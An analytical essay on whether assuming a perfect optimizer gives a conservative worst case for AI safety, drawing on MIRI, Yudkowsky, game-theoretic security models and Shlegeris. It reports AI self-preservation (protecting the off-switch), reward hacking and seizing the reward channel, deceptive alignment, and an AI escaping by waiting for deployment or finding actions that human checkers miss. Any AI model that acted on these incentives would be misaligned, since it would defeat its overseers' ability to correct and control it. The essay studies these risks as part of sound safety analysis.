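# The perfect optimizer as a worst case for AI safety: when the assumption is conservative and when it misleads

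## What does it mean to treat a perfect optimizer as the worst case?

A perfect optimizer is a hypothetical agent that always takes the available action that best serves its goal. Some AI safety researchers judge a design by assuming that the AI is a perfect optimizer. They reason that a weaker system would exploit the design's flaws less, so a design that is safe with a perfect optimizer should be safe with any real system.

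The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, illustrates the idea with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse uses to fill a cauldron. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom runs a program that predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those results and picks an action with a high score. If the score is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it is not, a mediocre broom carries water until the cauldron looks full, then stops. An ideal optimizer keeps pouring, because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full and another bucket makes it slightly more probable. Flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score, which depends only on whether the cauldron is full. MIRI notes that a realistic agent only pushes the score as high as its resources allow, even if a better action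 exists. An ideal optimizer is an agent without that limit.

The broom's score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. Test scores and learned rewards are proxy objectives in machine learning. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended, and *reward hacking* is scoring well on a proxy objective by means that defeat its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking among the accidents that come from having the wrong objective function. An AI system does not have to be very powerful to read a request too literally. In a hypothetical example from *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a user asks an AI to get a refund for a bad toaster, and the AI sends the retailer a legal threat on fake letterhead.

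Someone who treats a perfect optimizer as the worst case is using it as an *adversary model*, a description of what an attacker knows, can do and wants, against which security engineers judge a defence. This use rests on the *conservative assumption* that no real system could do more damage. A conservative assumption is meant to err only towards overstating danger, as when an engineer assumes the heaviest possible lorry in every lane of a bridge. The person hopes to get a *worst-case bound* that covers every real system. A worst-case bound is a limit on harm that holds for every case in a stated set, however unlikely. In symbols, harm(*x*) ≤ *b* for all *x* in *S*. The choice of *S* matters as much as the size of *b*, since the bound gives no information about anything outside *S*.

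### The claim in steps

1. An AI system is dangerous because it may find harmful options that serve its goal.
2. An ideal optimizer finds every such option that a weaker system would find, and others besides.
3. So a design that is safe with the ideal optimizer is safe with every weaker system too.

Part of this is plain logic. Let *A* be the set of harmful options that the ideal optimizer can find and *B* the set that some weaker system can find. If *B* is a subset of *A*, then a defence that blocks everything in *A* also blocks everything in *B*. But Step 1 also assumes that AI systems do their harm by finding harmful options that serve their goals, and it is an open question whether all, or even most, of their harm happens this way.

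A perfect optimizer is a reasonable starting point. A system may have harmful states so rare that chance would almost never reach them. Coral, a character in the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, points out that this changes once something is selecting for those states, because a search can reach possibilities the designer failed to imagine. She also holds that a system with no ways of misbehaving is safe however clever the enemy is. This second point makes the worst-case assumption attractive, because a designer who built such a system could stop estimating the enemy's intelligence.

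### From computer security to AI

The attitude behind the claim comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) observed that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". He once opened an ant farm and found a card for requesting live ants by mail. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone he named. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

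That definition doesn't require a perfect attacker. Schneier wanted designers to notice a weakness and question it, and he thought the habit would also serve consumers and citizens. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* reprinted the passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, worked out how much of it carries over to AI safety.

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky argues that although an AI is not supposed to be an enemy, designers who want a friendly one still have to ask, as an attacker would, whether it has some clever and unexpected way to get more of whatever it maximizes. His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence. No computer could run AIXI, but it is about as close to an ideal optimizer as a formal definition has come. It maximizes the number that arrives on a reward channel. Hutter pictured the programmers training the agent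 by controlling that channel. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing the channel from them. Yudkowsky does not call this a malfunction, because the formalism implies it.

A second example shows more clearly why it is useful to consider a perfect optimizer. An AI with a drive to compress its sensory data would do best by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key, which turns apparent noise into something almost perfectly compressible. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought such an AI would do science and create art, which would satisfy the drive better than doing nothing but less well than building these devices. Anyone who asks only what a fairly good compressor would do can miss the better strategy.

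Yudkowsky also describes the difference from ordinary engineering with a logical metaphor. A bridge builder needs *some design* that stands up (∃*d*), while a security engineer needs *some design* that defeats *every attack* the opponents can think of (∃*d* ∀*a*). The defence therefore depends on a guess about what the opponents can think of. Assuming an ideal opponent removes the need to guess, because the design must then defeat every possible attack.

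Yudkowsky concludes that designers should not try to build something strong enough to hold an ideal optimizer. Schneier had distinguished cryptography that stops your kid sister from cryptography that stops major governments. Yudkowsky adds a third adversary, a superintelligence, and calls security against it unobtainable, and very hard to verify even if we had it. He tells a story about a builder who proves that a password program can only reply "Yep" or "Nope", locks the machine in a fortress and stops worrying. The program checks a password byte by byte and quits at the first mismatch, so the time it takes to reply "Nope" reveals how much of the guess was right. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered the wording of the replies and left out their timing, so the builder had chosen the wrong *S*.

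Yudkowsky's advice in *Niceness is the first line of defense* is to avoid having such an opponent. He wants designers to start by thinking as if confinement and similar measures did not exist, and to aim for an AI that will not want to hurt people however much power it has.

### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome, then asks whether its code, as written, would cause harm. If it would, he counts that as a bug, even if nobody expects the AI ever to have such power, because a program's safety shouldn't depend on its ignorance and weakness.

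Yudkowsky compares this standard to one in spaceflight. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and blow up a rocket's engines. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, its engineers would conclude that the program had a major bug, since the odd case shows that the code mishandles some general case. (*AI safety mindset* makes a similar analogy with a space probe.) Yudkowsky allows that this standard might be a poor use of limited resources for some software, such as a word processor that nobody uses for critical work.

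In practice, guesses about what an AI cannot work out or do should not be "load-bearing", meaning that the safety argument should not fail if they are wrong. For example, a plan in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button assumes that no gain will happen faster than they can react. Yudkowsky prefers an AI that itself detects a new capability and pauses until somebody approves its use. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because even if many strange new options suddenly appear, they stay off-limits until the users approve them.

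Yudkowsky's test requires a design that never searches for ways to do harm, even when everyone expects the search to find nothing. He does not predict that any AI will become omnipotent, or require walls that would hold an omnipotent AI. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website where the test also appeared, compares this to the design of a toaster, which nobody builds with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again. Precautions that do oppose the AI, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are a second line of defence, and for these Yudkowsky is happy for designers to estimate the AI's actual powers.

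Yudkowsky concedes that an AI might be unable to use sudden unlimited power well, or even safely. It can still pass the test if it detects that something strange has happened and shuts itself down. The agent in the test therefore has unlimited knowledge and options, but it need not use them perfectly, as an ideal optimizer would.

Yudkowsky infers that a design is flawed if it would fail when the AI is omnipotent. He does not argue that a design which passes this test must be safe at every lower level of ability, which is what step 3 asserts. People who cite the test in support of step 3 therefore have to argue for that themselves.

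The comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* contain an early objection. The comments are unsigned, but a later one names the objector as Paul, almost certainly Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano imagines an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world with many AIs, and asks whether the whole must stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thinks such safety would be nice to have but is ambitious, and he does not expect large gaps in power to open up unnoticed in normal operation. Whether to design for these gaps depends on how plausible they are, which is an empirical question. He anticipates the reply that nobody can know the real gap is small enough, but he is not persuaded, because designers can say fairly precisely how small it needs to be.

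The replier answers with an emphatic yes, arguing that if a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets too much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have built it to detect the gap and either limit A or shut down. The replier then asks what mechanism would keep the system safe if such a gap did occur. A third commenter points out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

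That observation seems right. The disagreement is that Christiano offers a probability and the replier wants a mechanism. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a detector that trips when A gets "too far ahead" needs a threshold, and Christiano holds that designers can state one. The example also complicates the word "perfect". An AI system that watches another for misconduct does its job better the more capable it is, so making every component ideal at once is not obviously the worst case, and a highly capable subsystem with a weak monitor looks worse.

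### Prediction, bound or test for flaws

People who invoke the ideal optimizer may be doing any of several things, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave another untouched.

Some writers use the perfect optimizer as a *prediction* that capable AI systems will behave roughly like one. Omohundro (2008) argued this way about restraints. If designers give a system a "revulsion" against changing its own machine code, the system can still gain from such changes, so he expected it to look for other ways to get those gains, for instance by building an improved version of itself or running new algorithms in external "assistants". The behaviour of real systems can count against such a prediction. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputes the starting point. He writes that the rational agent in these arguments began as an idealized model of human decision makers, and that the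 AI systems developers produce are quite unlike minds.

Others use it as a *bound*. They claim only that real systems do no more harm than the ideal would, so they can agree with everything Drexler says about present systems. The claim in steps is a bound in this sense. Taylor et al. (2016) come close to it in their research agenda for advanced machine learning. They call a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or being unable to come up with a particular strategy. To refute the bound, a critic needs a design that is safe with the ideal optimizer but dangerous with a weaker one.

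The omnipotence test is mainly a test for design flaws. It works like an extreme input that a programmer feeds to a piece of code, and it can be useful even if no real system resembles the ideal and no bound follows, provided that a failure in the extreme case points to a fault that matters in ordinary ones. In security, some flaws that looked harmless have turned out to matter. Ed Felten, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, described one in CITP's *The Security Mindset and “Harmless Failures”*. Companies were sending email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, including bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq. Felten's moral was that one can try to work out which harmless-looking failures are dangerous, which protects people who are clever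 enough, or one can fix them all.

Yudkowsky and Christiano differed on how far that moral extends to AI. In a comment on their disagreements, Yudkowsky (2015) compared building a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle, where one O-ring at the wrong temperature will destroy the shuttle. He guessed that Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor-seeming structural problems add up to certain death, but warned that this guess might be a caricature.

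### Two objections

The first objection is that imperfect systems fail in ways that ideal ones do not. Real systems have *bounded rationality*, meaning that limited computation, limited information and error shape their decisions. They can *blunder*, taking a harmful action that does not serve even their own goals. A safety method that relies on a system's competence may also stop working if the system is less capable than assumed. Researchers say such a method lacks *robustness to scaling down*. In 2008, a reader named Pat Cahalan made a similar point in a comment on Schneier's essay. He distinguished failures that an intelligent opponent engineers from those caused by nature or accident, and added that the latter are often orders of magnitude more likely.

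The second objection is that defences built against a perfect optimizer can be vacuous or misplaced. A *vacuous bound* is a true bound too loose to rule out anything that matters. Misplaced effort is a separate complaint, and Schneier himself attacked worst-case thinking in 2010. An unsigned comment under Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies the complaint to AI. The commenter finds it "pretty defensible" to assume that maximizers might maximize really well, but doubts that the resulting problems deserve priority. Some approaches to controlling AI would make it a hundred times as expensive to run, and would fail for that reason regardless of what an ideal optimizer could do to them. Researchers with limited time therefore have to choose which kind of failure to work on first.

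## When does a defence against a perfect opponent also hold against weaker ones?

A defence that blocks every harmful option an ideal optimizer can find will stop weaker agents too. But many defences leave harmful options open and rely on the agent having no reason to take them, so what the agent wants matters as much as what it can find. For example, a fine for speeding leaves drivers able to speed, and a driver who is bad at judging his own interests may do so anyway.

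### The agent's best option and our worst one

Give every action *a* that the agent could take two numbers. *U*(*a*) is how well the action serves the agent's goal, and *H*(*a*) is how much harm it does to us. The ideal optimizer takes the action with the highest *U*. Call that action *m*. The claim is then:

*H*(*a*) ≤ *H*(*m*) for every action *a* that a weaker agent with the same goal might take.

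A defence against a perfect optimizer also holds against weaker ones if the harm to us, *H*, rises with the agent's utility, *U*, because the action that is best for the agent is then the worst for us. Otherwise, it may fail. Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, which do 1, 0 and 9 units of harm. A perfect optimizer takes the first and does 1 unit of harm, but an agent that pursues the same goal badly may take the third and do 9.

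The maximum of *H* over all the actions is a different quantity, which is 9 in this example. No agent with these three actions can do more harm than that, whatever it wants and however badly it reasons, so the maximum is always an upper bound on the harm. It is also the harm that an ideal optimizer would do if its goal were to hurt us, so it is easy to confuse with the harm from an ideal optimizer that wants something else. In their lecture slides *Maxmin Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that someone conservative would plan against this maximum, and so would "a paranoid agent who believes everyone is out to get him".

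The trouble with this bound is that it counts actions nobody has a motive to take. If an AI system can write to a company's database, the maximum of *H* includes deleting the database, even if the system would gain nothing by it.

The ideal optimizer is the worst case under every choice of safeguards only if *H* never falls as *U* rises. For one fixed list of actions, it is enough that the agent's favourite is also the most harmful. But each safeguard designers add removes some actions, and the agent then chooses from those that remain. Suppose only two actions, *a* and *b*, remain, and the agent prefers *a*. The ideal optimizer takes *a*, so it is the worst case only if *a* does at least as much harm as *b*. Safeguards could leave any pair of actions, so the same condition must hold for every pair.

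When outcomes depend on chance, a weaker agent can do more harm on average than a perfect optimizer, even if harm (*H*) always rises with the AI's utility (*U*). Suppose an AI can end up with nothing (*U* = 0, *H* = 0), a stolen file (*U* = 2, *H* = 1) or control of a whole network (*U* = 3, *H* = 10). It must choose between stealing the file for certain and a gamble with equal chances of nothing and the network. The gamble's average utility is 1.5, less than the file's 2, so a perfect optimizer steals the file and does 1 unit of harm. A weaker agent that misjudges the odds and gambles does 5 units of harm on average.

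Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove what full opposition requires. If two sides rank every pair of options in opposite order, gambles included, then one side's utility is a positive affine transformation of the negative of the other's. In the present notation:

*H* = *αU* + *β*, with *α* > 0.

Our harm is then the agent's gain, measured in different units and from a different starting point. A conflict like this is *zero-sum*, meaning that, in suitable units, whatever one side gains the other loses. Khan and colleagues also warn that a game can be fully adversarial over sure outcomes and stop being so once the players randomize, as happened with the file and the network.

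### A game in which the claim holds

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, which covers zero-sum games between two players who each have a finite number of moves. The players may randomize by giving each move a probability. Let *x* be the defender's probabilities, *y* the attacker's, and *L*(*x*, *y*) the defender's average loss. Then:

min over *x* of [max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*)] = max over *y* of [min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

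If both sides play optimally, the expected loss is the same number *v*, the value of the game, whether the defender or the attacker commits to probabilities first, as the computer scientist Nisarg Shah notes in his lecture slides. Yanovskaya, in *Minimax principle*, describes this as a guarantee for each side, since the defender can keep the loss to at most *v* and the attacker can keep it to at least *v*. A defender therefore loses nothing if the attacker learns the probabilities, provided that the attacker doesn't learn which option was randomly selected.

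Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, worth 4 and 1. The defender loses nothing if the attacked site is guarded and the site's full value if it is not. The attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible. If the defender guards the first site with probability *p*, the expected loss is 4(1 − *p*) from an attack there and *p* from an attack on the second site. At *p* = 0.8, both equal 0.8, so the defender loses 0.8 on average regardless of the attacker's skill.

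The defender can't get a better guarantee than this, because a lower *p* makes the first site a better target and a higher *p* makes the second a better one. The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by attacking the first site with probability 0.2. The average loss is then 0.8 × 1 if the guard is at the first site and 0.2 × 4 if the guard is at the second. Both are equal to 0.8, so the value of the game is 0.8.

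The careful plan loses more than necessary when the attacker is weak. If the defender knows that the attacker chooses a site at random, always guarding the first is better. Half the attacks then fail and the other half cause a loss of 1, for an average loss of 0.5. The careful plan still loses 0.8, which is 0.3 more. But an attacker who noticed that the guard never moves would go to the second site every time, and the loss would rise to 1. Whether protection against such an attacker is worth the extra 0.3 depends on how sure the defender is about the attacker. In this game, assuming a perfect attacker errs only on the side of caution.

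However, the defender has to use the bound, not a forecast of what a perfect attacker will do. Always guarding the second site also loses 0.8 against an attacker who follows the plan above, because only the one in five attacks on the first site succeed, and these each lose the defender 4. Under the forecast, this defence looks as good as the careful one, but it loses 2 against an attacker who chooses at random.

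### A game in which the claim fails

The next example changes what the two sides care about. The defender loses 10 if an attack on site A succeeds and 1 if an attack on site B succeeds. The attacker gains 1 from a success at A and 3 from a success at B. For instance, A could be a water treatment plant, B a jeweller's shop, and the attacker a thief. The defender again has one guard, and an attack on a guarded site gets the attacker nothing.

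If the defender guards A with probability *p*, attacking A is worth 1 − *p* to the attacker and attacking B is worth 3*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.25. A perfect attacker chooses A when *p* is lower and B when it is higher. An attack on B does the defender little harm, with an average loss of *p*. The best plan against a perfect attacker is therefore to guard A a quarter of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker choose B if it breaks ties in the defender's favour. The average loss is then 0.25.

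Against an attacker who picks a site at random, the same plan loses 7.5 half the time and 0.25 the other half, for an average of 3.875, which is more than fifteen times its loss against the perfect attacker.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because at exactly 0.25 the attacker is indifferent between the sites, so picking at random isn't a mistake. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the rule for ties exists to make the solution well defined, and that a defender can generally adjust the plan slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the target the defender prefers. Here the defender can raise *p* to 0.26. Site B is then worth 0.78 to the attacker and site A is worth 0.74, so attacking A is a mistake. It lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.04 but raises the defender's average loss by 7.14, from 0.26 to 7.40.

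| Chance of guarding A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a random attacker | Loss if the attacker always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 3.83 | 7.40 |
| 10/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The middle row shows the plan that minimizes the maximum of *H*. An attack on A does 10(1 − *p*) of harm on average and an attack on B does *p*, and these are equal at *p* = 10/11. The average harm is then about 0.91 whatever the attacker wants and however well the attacker chooses. The perfect attacker does more harm under this plan than under the first, where the average would be only 0.26.

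So a weaker agent can do more harm than a perfect one when its goal is something other than harming us. The first plan left the water plant nearly undefended and relied on the thief's good judgement to keep him away. A defender who tested that plan only against a perfect thief would see an average loss of 0.26 and conclude that the plan was excellent.

### What a plan for a perfect attacker minimizes

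Computer scientists know games like this one as *Stackelberg games*. One side commits to a plan, and the other sees the plan and responds. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems built on this model, one that scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and one that assigned US air marshals to flights. Both assumed an attacker who responds perfectly, and neither treated the conflict as zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack, or a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. (A later section covers how such assumptions fared against human attackers.)

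Korzhyk and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the plan with *p* = 0.25 goes wrong. They prove that, in games where a defender who can guard a set of targets can also guard any subset of it, the best plan against a perfect attacker also minimizes the attacker's maximum gain. But a defender who wants a guarantee should minimize their own maximum loss. These goals are equivalent in zero-sum games but can require different plans in other games. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at each and nothing otherwise. The defender minimizes the attacker's maximum gain by guarding each target with probability 1/3, but gets the best guarantee by guarding them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, respectively.

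They also describe a game in which both sides do better when the attacker chooses the first of two targets. Each side gets 2 or 3 from an attack on the first target and 0 or 1 from an attack on the second, depending on whether a guard is present. A perfect attacker therefore always picks the first. An attacker who mistakenly attacks the second leaves both sides worse off, however the defender places the guards.

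A defender can also plan for an attacker who makes only limited mistakes. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker make any mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by less than some amount *δ*, and plans for whichever of those mistakes hurts the defender most. In the thief example, the defender guards A with probability (1 + *δ*)/4, which makes A worse than B for the thief by *δ*. The defender's average loss is then at most (1 + *δ*)/4. Once this limit reaches 10/11, the defender may as well plan for any attacker at all. With *δ* = 1, the defender guards A half the time and loses at most 0.5 on average.

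Gan and colleagues prove that in general the defender's guarantee never improves as the attacker's allowed error grows, and that it always lies between what the defender gets from a perfect attacker and what the defender can secure against any attacker. They also construct a game in which the plans for these two extremes both fall short of the best plan for an intermediate level of error by at least a quarter of the range of payoffs. Even approximating this last plan closely is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large game, whereas planning for a perfect attacker is tractable. I suspect this is part of why people assume a perfect attacker.

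In *Monotonic Maximin*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues assume only that a weaker attacker is never more likely to choose a worse target than a better one, as the attacker sees it. In their example, with three targets and one guard, the plan for a perfect attacker leaves all three targets equally attractive. The defender gains about 3.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, but loses 3.8 on average if the attacker picks at random. The plan that allows for any attacker loses 4.38, so against a random attacker it does worse than the plan for a perfect one. Jiang and colleagues' own plan loses at most 3.65 to any attacker who fits their assumption. They also prove that in a zero-sum game their plan is the same as the plan for any attacker, so the assumption gives the defender no better guarantee there.

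### Conditions for the claim

The claim that a weaker agent does no more harm than the ideal one is valid in any of these cases:

- The conflict is zero-sum, so that *H* = *αU* + *β* with *α* > 0. The claim then holds for every defence, including those that involve chance.
- Nothing depends on chance, *H* never falls as *U* rises, and actions that the agent likes equally do equal harm. This also works for every defence.
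- The agent's favourite among the actions that a particular defence leaves open is also the most harmful of them. The designer has to check this again whenever the defence changes.
- The defence limits the maximum of *H* directly. The agent's goal then doesn't matter, and nor does its skill.

All four also require the list to include every action available to the weaker agent, even those that an ideal optimizer could take but would never choose. A designer who writes the list by asking what a clever agent would try will leave out the things that only a confused agent would do.

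A defence that blocks every harmful option the ideal optimizer can find, as in the subset argument, limits the maximum of *H*, so it meets the last condition. If a defence only makes those options unattractive, it must meet one of the other conditions to hold against weaker opponents too.

### Why an AI's goals are rarely the opposite of ours

For a conflict with an AI to be zero-sum, the AI would have to rank every pair of outcomes in the reverse of our order. It would have to prefer a famine to a good harvest, and even lost keys to found ones. The zero-sum model might be a good one for the conflict between a particular victim and an AI built to hurt them. Ordinary developers, however, train their systems on proxy objectives, chosen because high scores usually go with results that people want. A flawed proxy objective ranks outcomes as we do over much of its range and differently in places.

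Mickey's broom is not his opponent, because it doesn't care whether the workshop floods as long as the cauldron is full. They even share an interest, since neither wants the cauldron to crack. A clumsy broom might drop a bucket on the cauldron and leave both of them worse off, which an ideal broom would take care not to do. When the same outcome would be bad for both people and an AI, a blunder can cause harm that an ideal optimizer would avoid for its own reasons.

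The best reply is that the AI's final goal may matter less than what it needs along the way. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes an instrumentally convergent goal as, roughly, one that a wide variety of agents would find useful for whatever else they want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and self-preservation among the proposed examples. An AI can't fetch coffee once someone switches it off, so even this harmless goal gives it some reason to protect the switch. Only one side can then get its way over the switch, even though the AI's wish for coffee doesn't conflict with what we want.

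Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* because they found the existing arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical. According to MIRI's summary, agents in the model trade and cooperate only while that gets them more than taking the resources by force or other means. The agents also have an incentive to reshape the places where humans live, unless they place some value on those places for their own sake.

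A zero-sum conflict is a closely related case. If the AI takes *r* of a fixed stock *R* of some resource, we are left with *R* − *r*. The AI's gain and our loss both rise with *r*, so *H* rises with *U*. A weaker AI takes less and so does less harm, as the claim requires.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap big enough to keep the Earth lit would reduce the energy it collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. A comment under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay, quotes the condition the argument depends on, that the superintelligences "don't care about you". If that condition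 holds, the argument is a good reason to treat the perfect optimizer as the worst case, because it would close the gap, whereas an agent that ignored differences of one part in a billion would leave it open.

But competition for resources makes a conflict close to zero-sum only while the total stock stays fixed. Both sides can gain if trade increases the stock, or lose if fighting destroys it. Suppose people depend on 10 units of some resource. An ideal optimizer takes 9 without damaging any, so it gains 9 and does 9 units of harm. A clumsier AI with the same goal tries to take 9 but accidentally destroys all 10. It gains nothing and does more harm than the ideal optimizer.

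## Should the worst case cover ability, goals or internal workings?

The clumsy AI that destroys all 10 units has the same goal as the ideal optimizer that takes 9. A worst-case bound covers the clumsy AI only if *S*, the set of cases, includes agents that pursue their goals badly. *S* depends on what the designer allows to vary, which could be the system's ability, its goal or the mechanism that produces its behaviour.

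A worst case over *ability* considers a set of agents that share a fixed goal but differ in how many options they find. Each agent takes the option it has found that best serves its goal. The subset argument uses this set, with the ideal optimizer as the most able agent. The set includes an AI that turns out to be much cleverer than its designers expected, but not one with a different goal. It also leaves out blunders, because these agents never misjudge the options they have found. Even within this set, the ideal optimizer may not be the most harmful agent. In the earlier example with three actions, an agent that finds only the least useful one does 9 units of harm instead of 1.

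In a worst case over *goals*, the agent is perfect but could want anything. It could be a vandal who wants to poison the water supply or a thief who would rather rob a jeweller's shop. No agent in this set makes mistakes, but a limit on the harm a perfect vandal can do also limits the harm a blundering agent can do, as long as the designer has listed the actions that only a confused agent would take. The designer may still assume that the monitors and other machines around the agent work properly.

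In a worst case over *mechanisms*, *S* includes anything that could produce the system's outputs, such as a planner with a goal, a network that has memorized its answers or a planner with a faulty memory chip. Only this set includes agents that blunder. It also makes a useful bound hardest to get, because if every part of a system may do anything, the bound is the most harm the system could do.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

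A designer who has chosen *S* still needs a reason to plan for its worst member instead of a typical one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people often conflate several different reasons for doing this.

One reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimizing against you. Suppose ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that they miss, however rare such actions are, and he thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right in such cases. But he puts less weight than Yudkowsky on the possibility that an AI becomes superintelligent during training and uses novel physics to escape from an isolated computer. He thinks the AI would probably just wait until its developers deployed it to the internet.

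Alternatively, most of the possibilities may be bad even though nothing is selecting for the bad ones. Shlegeris's example is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training has more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training, than to robust alignment. If so, SGD will probably produce a misaligned model, even though it doesn't select for misalignment. Shlegeris says that if half the models SGD might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving.

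The risk from training therefore depends on how common harmful models are, "not whether they exist at all". Suppose training has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a model that passes every test and later causes a disaster. A new test that catches nine-tenths of these models cuts the risk to about 1 in 1,000. But a safeguard that blocks nine-tenths of a misaligned AI's escape routes may achieve almost nothing, because the AI can use one of the others. So a designer needs a worst-case bound on the AI's search for escape routes and a probability that training produces such an AI. Retraining until a model passes can make this distinction less clear, because it selects for any model that passes, including one that only looks safe.

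Shlegeris also describes reasons to assume the worst case without expecting it. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private then will also work in easier cases. Some alignment researchers likewise assume they have no tools for interpreting a model's internal workings, because they want a method that doesn't rely on such tools. This reasoning is sound for eavesdropping, since someone who intercepts fewer messages learns no more than someone who reads them all. But a less skilful attacker isn't always an easier case, as the two-site games showed.

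Another reason is that effort may have more effect in some worlds than in others. Shlegeris supposes that the probability of success, *p*, is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

Extra progress then raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises *p* about 25 times as much when *p* is 50%. The argument therefore favours pessimistic assumptions only for people who think disaster is unlikely, who should work on worlds that are worse than they expect. People who think disaster is likely should work on worlds that are better than they expect.

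Shlegeris calls stamping out many individually unlikely problems "Murphyjitsu". For example, a terrorist might join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but guesses that there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If 100 independent scenarios each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that people's plans are generally too optimistic.

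Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus your efforts on worlds where they do. An AI that searches for gaps in your defences is a reason to believe that things will go badly. The cryptographers' reason and the logistic argument concern where to focus your efforts.

Your reason for considering a worst case affects how you can answer someone who calls it far-fetched. If you assume an AI is optimizing against you, the objector has to show that it isn't, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. If you claim that most models are bad, the disagreement is about the actual distribution of models. If you only want a general solution, you can agree that the scenario is unlikely and work on it anyway.

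One reviewer, commenting under the essay, calls it "relatively banal meta-commentary" and a list with no clear through-line. The reviewer complains that Shlegeris mentions the logistic argument without developing it, and that his section on the differences only lists things to say when challenged. Another reviewer writes that the essay showed them they had been muddled about the topic and gave them a good framework for it. The criticism of the list is fair, since the planning fallacy gets only one sentence. But the suggested replies to challenges are more useful than the critic allows, because they show what evidence would count against each kind of pessimism.

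### Machines that stop and machines that do anything

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers run the same calculation on several machines so that the system keeps working when some of them fail. The number of machines they need depends on what a failed machine might do, and they have worked out exactly how many it takes to allow for every mechanism of failure.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Some of these generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and it must be the commander's if he is loyal. The traitors may do anything, such as telling different generals different things. Engineers use the term *Byzantine fault* for a failure in which a machine may likewise do anything, whether it is broken or controlled by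 an enemy.

Three generals can't reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which of them is lying, and he has to obey his direct order in case the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 2 must do the same, so a traitorous commander can send one of them to attack and the other to retreat. Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because each of the three lieutenants can tell the other two what order he received and then follow the majority. Tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals in total.

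This result assumes that every message arrives as sent and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message. It also assumes that the generals don't sign their messages. With signatures that nobody can forge, they can cope with any number of traitors.

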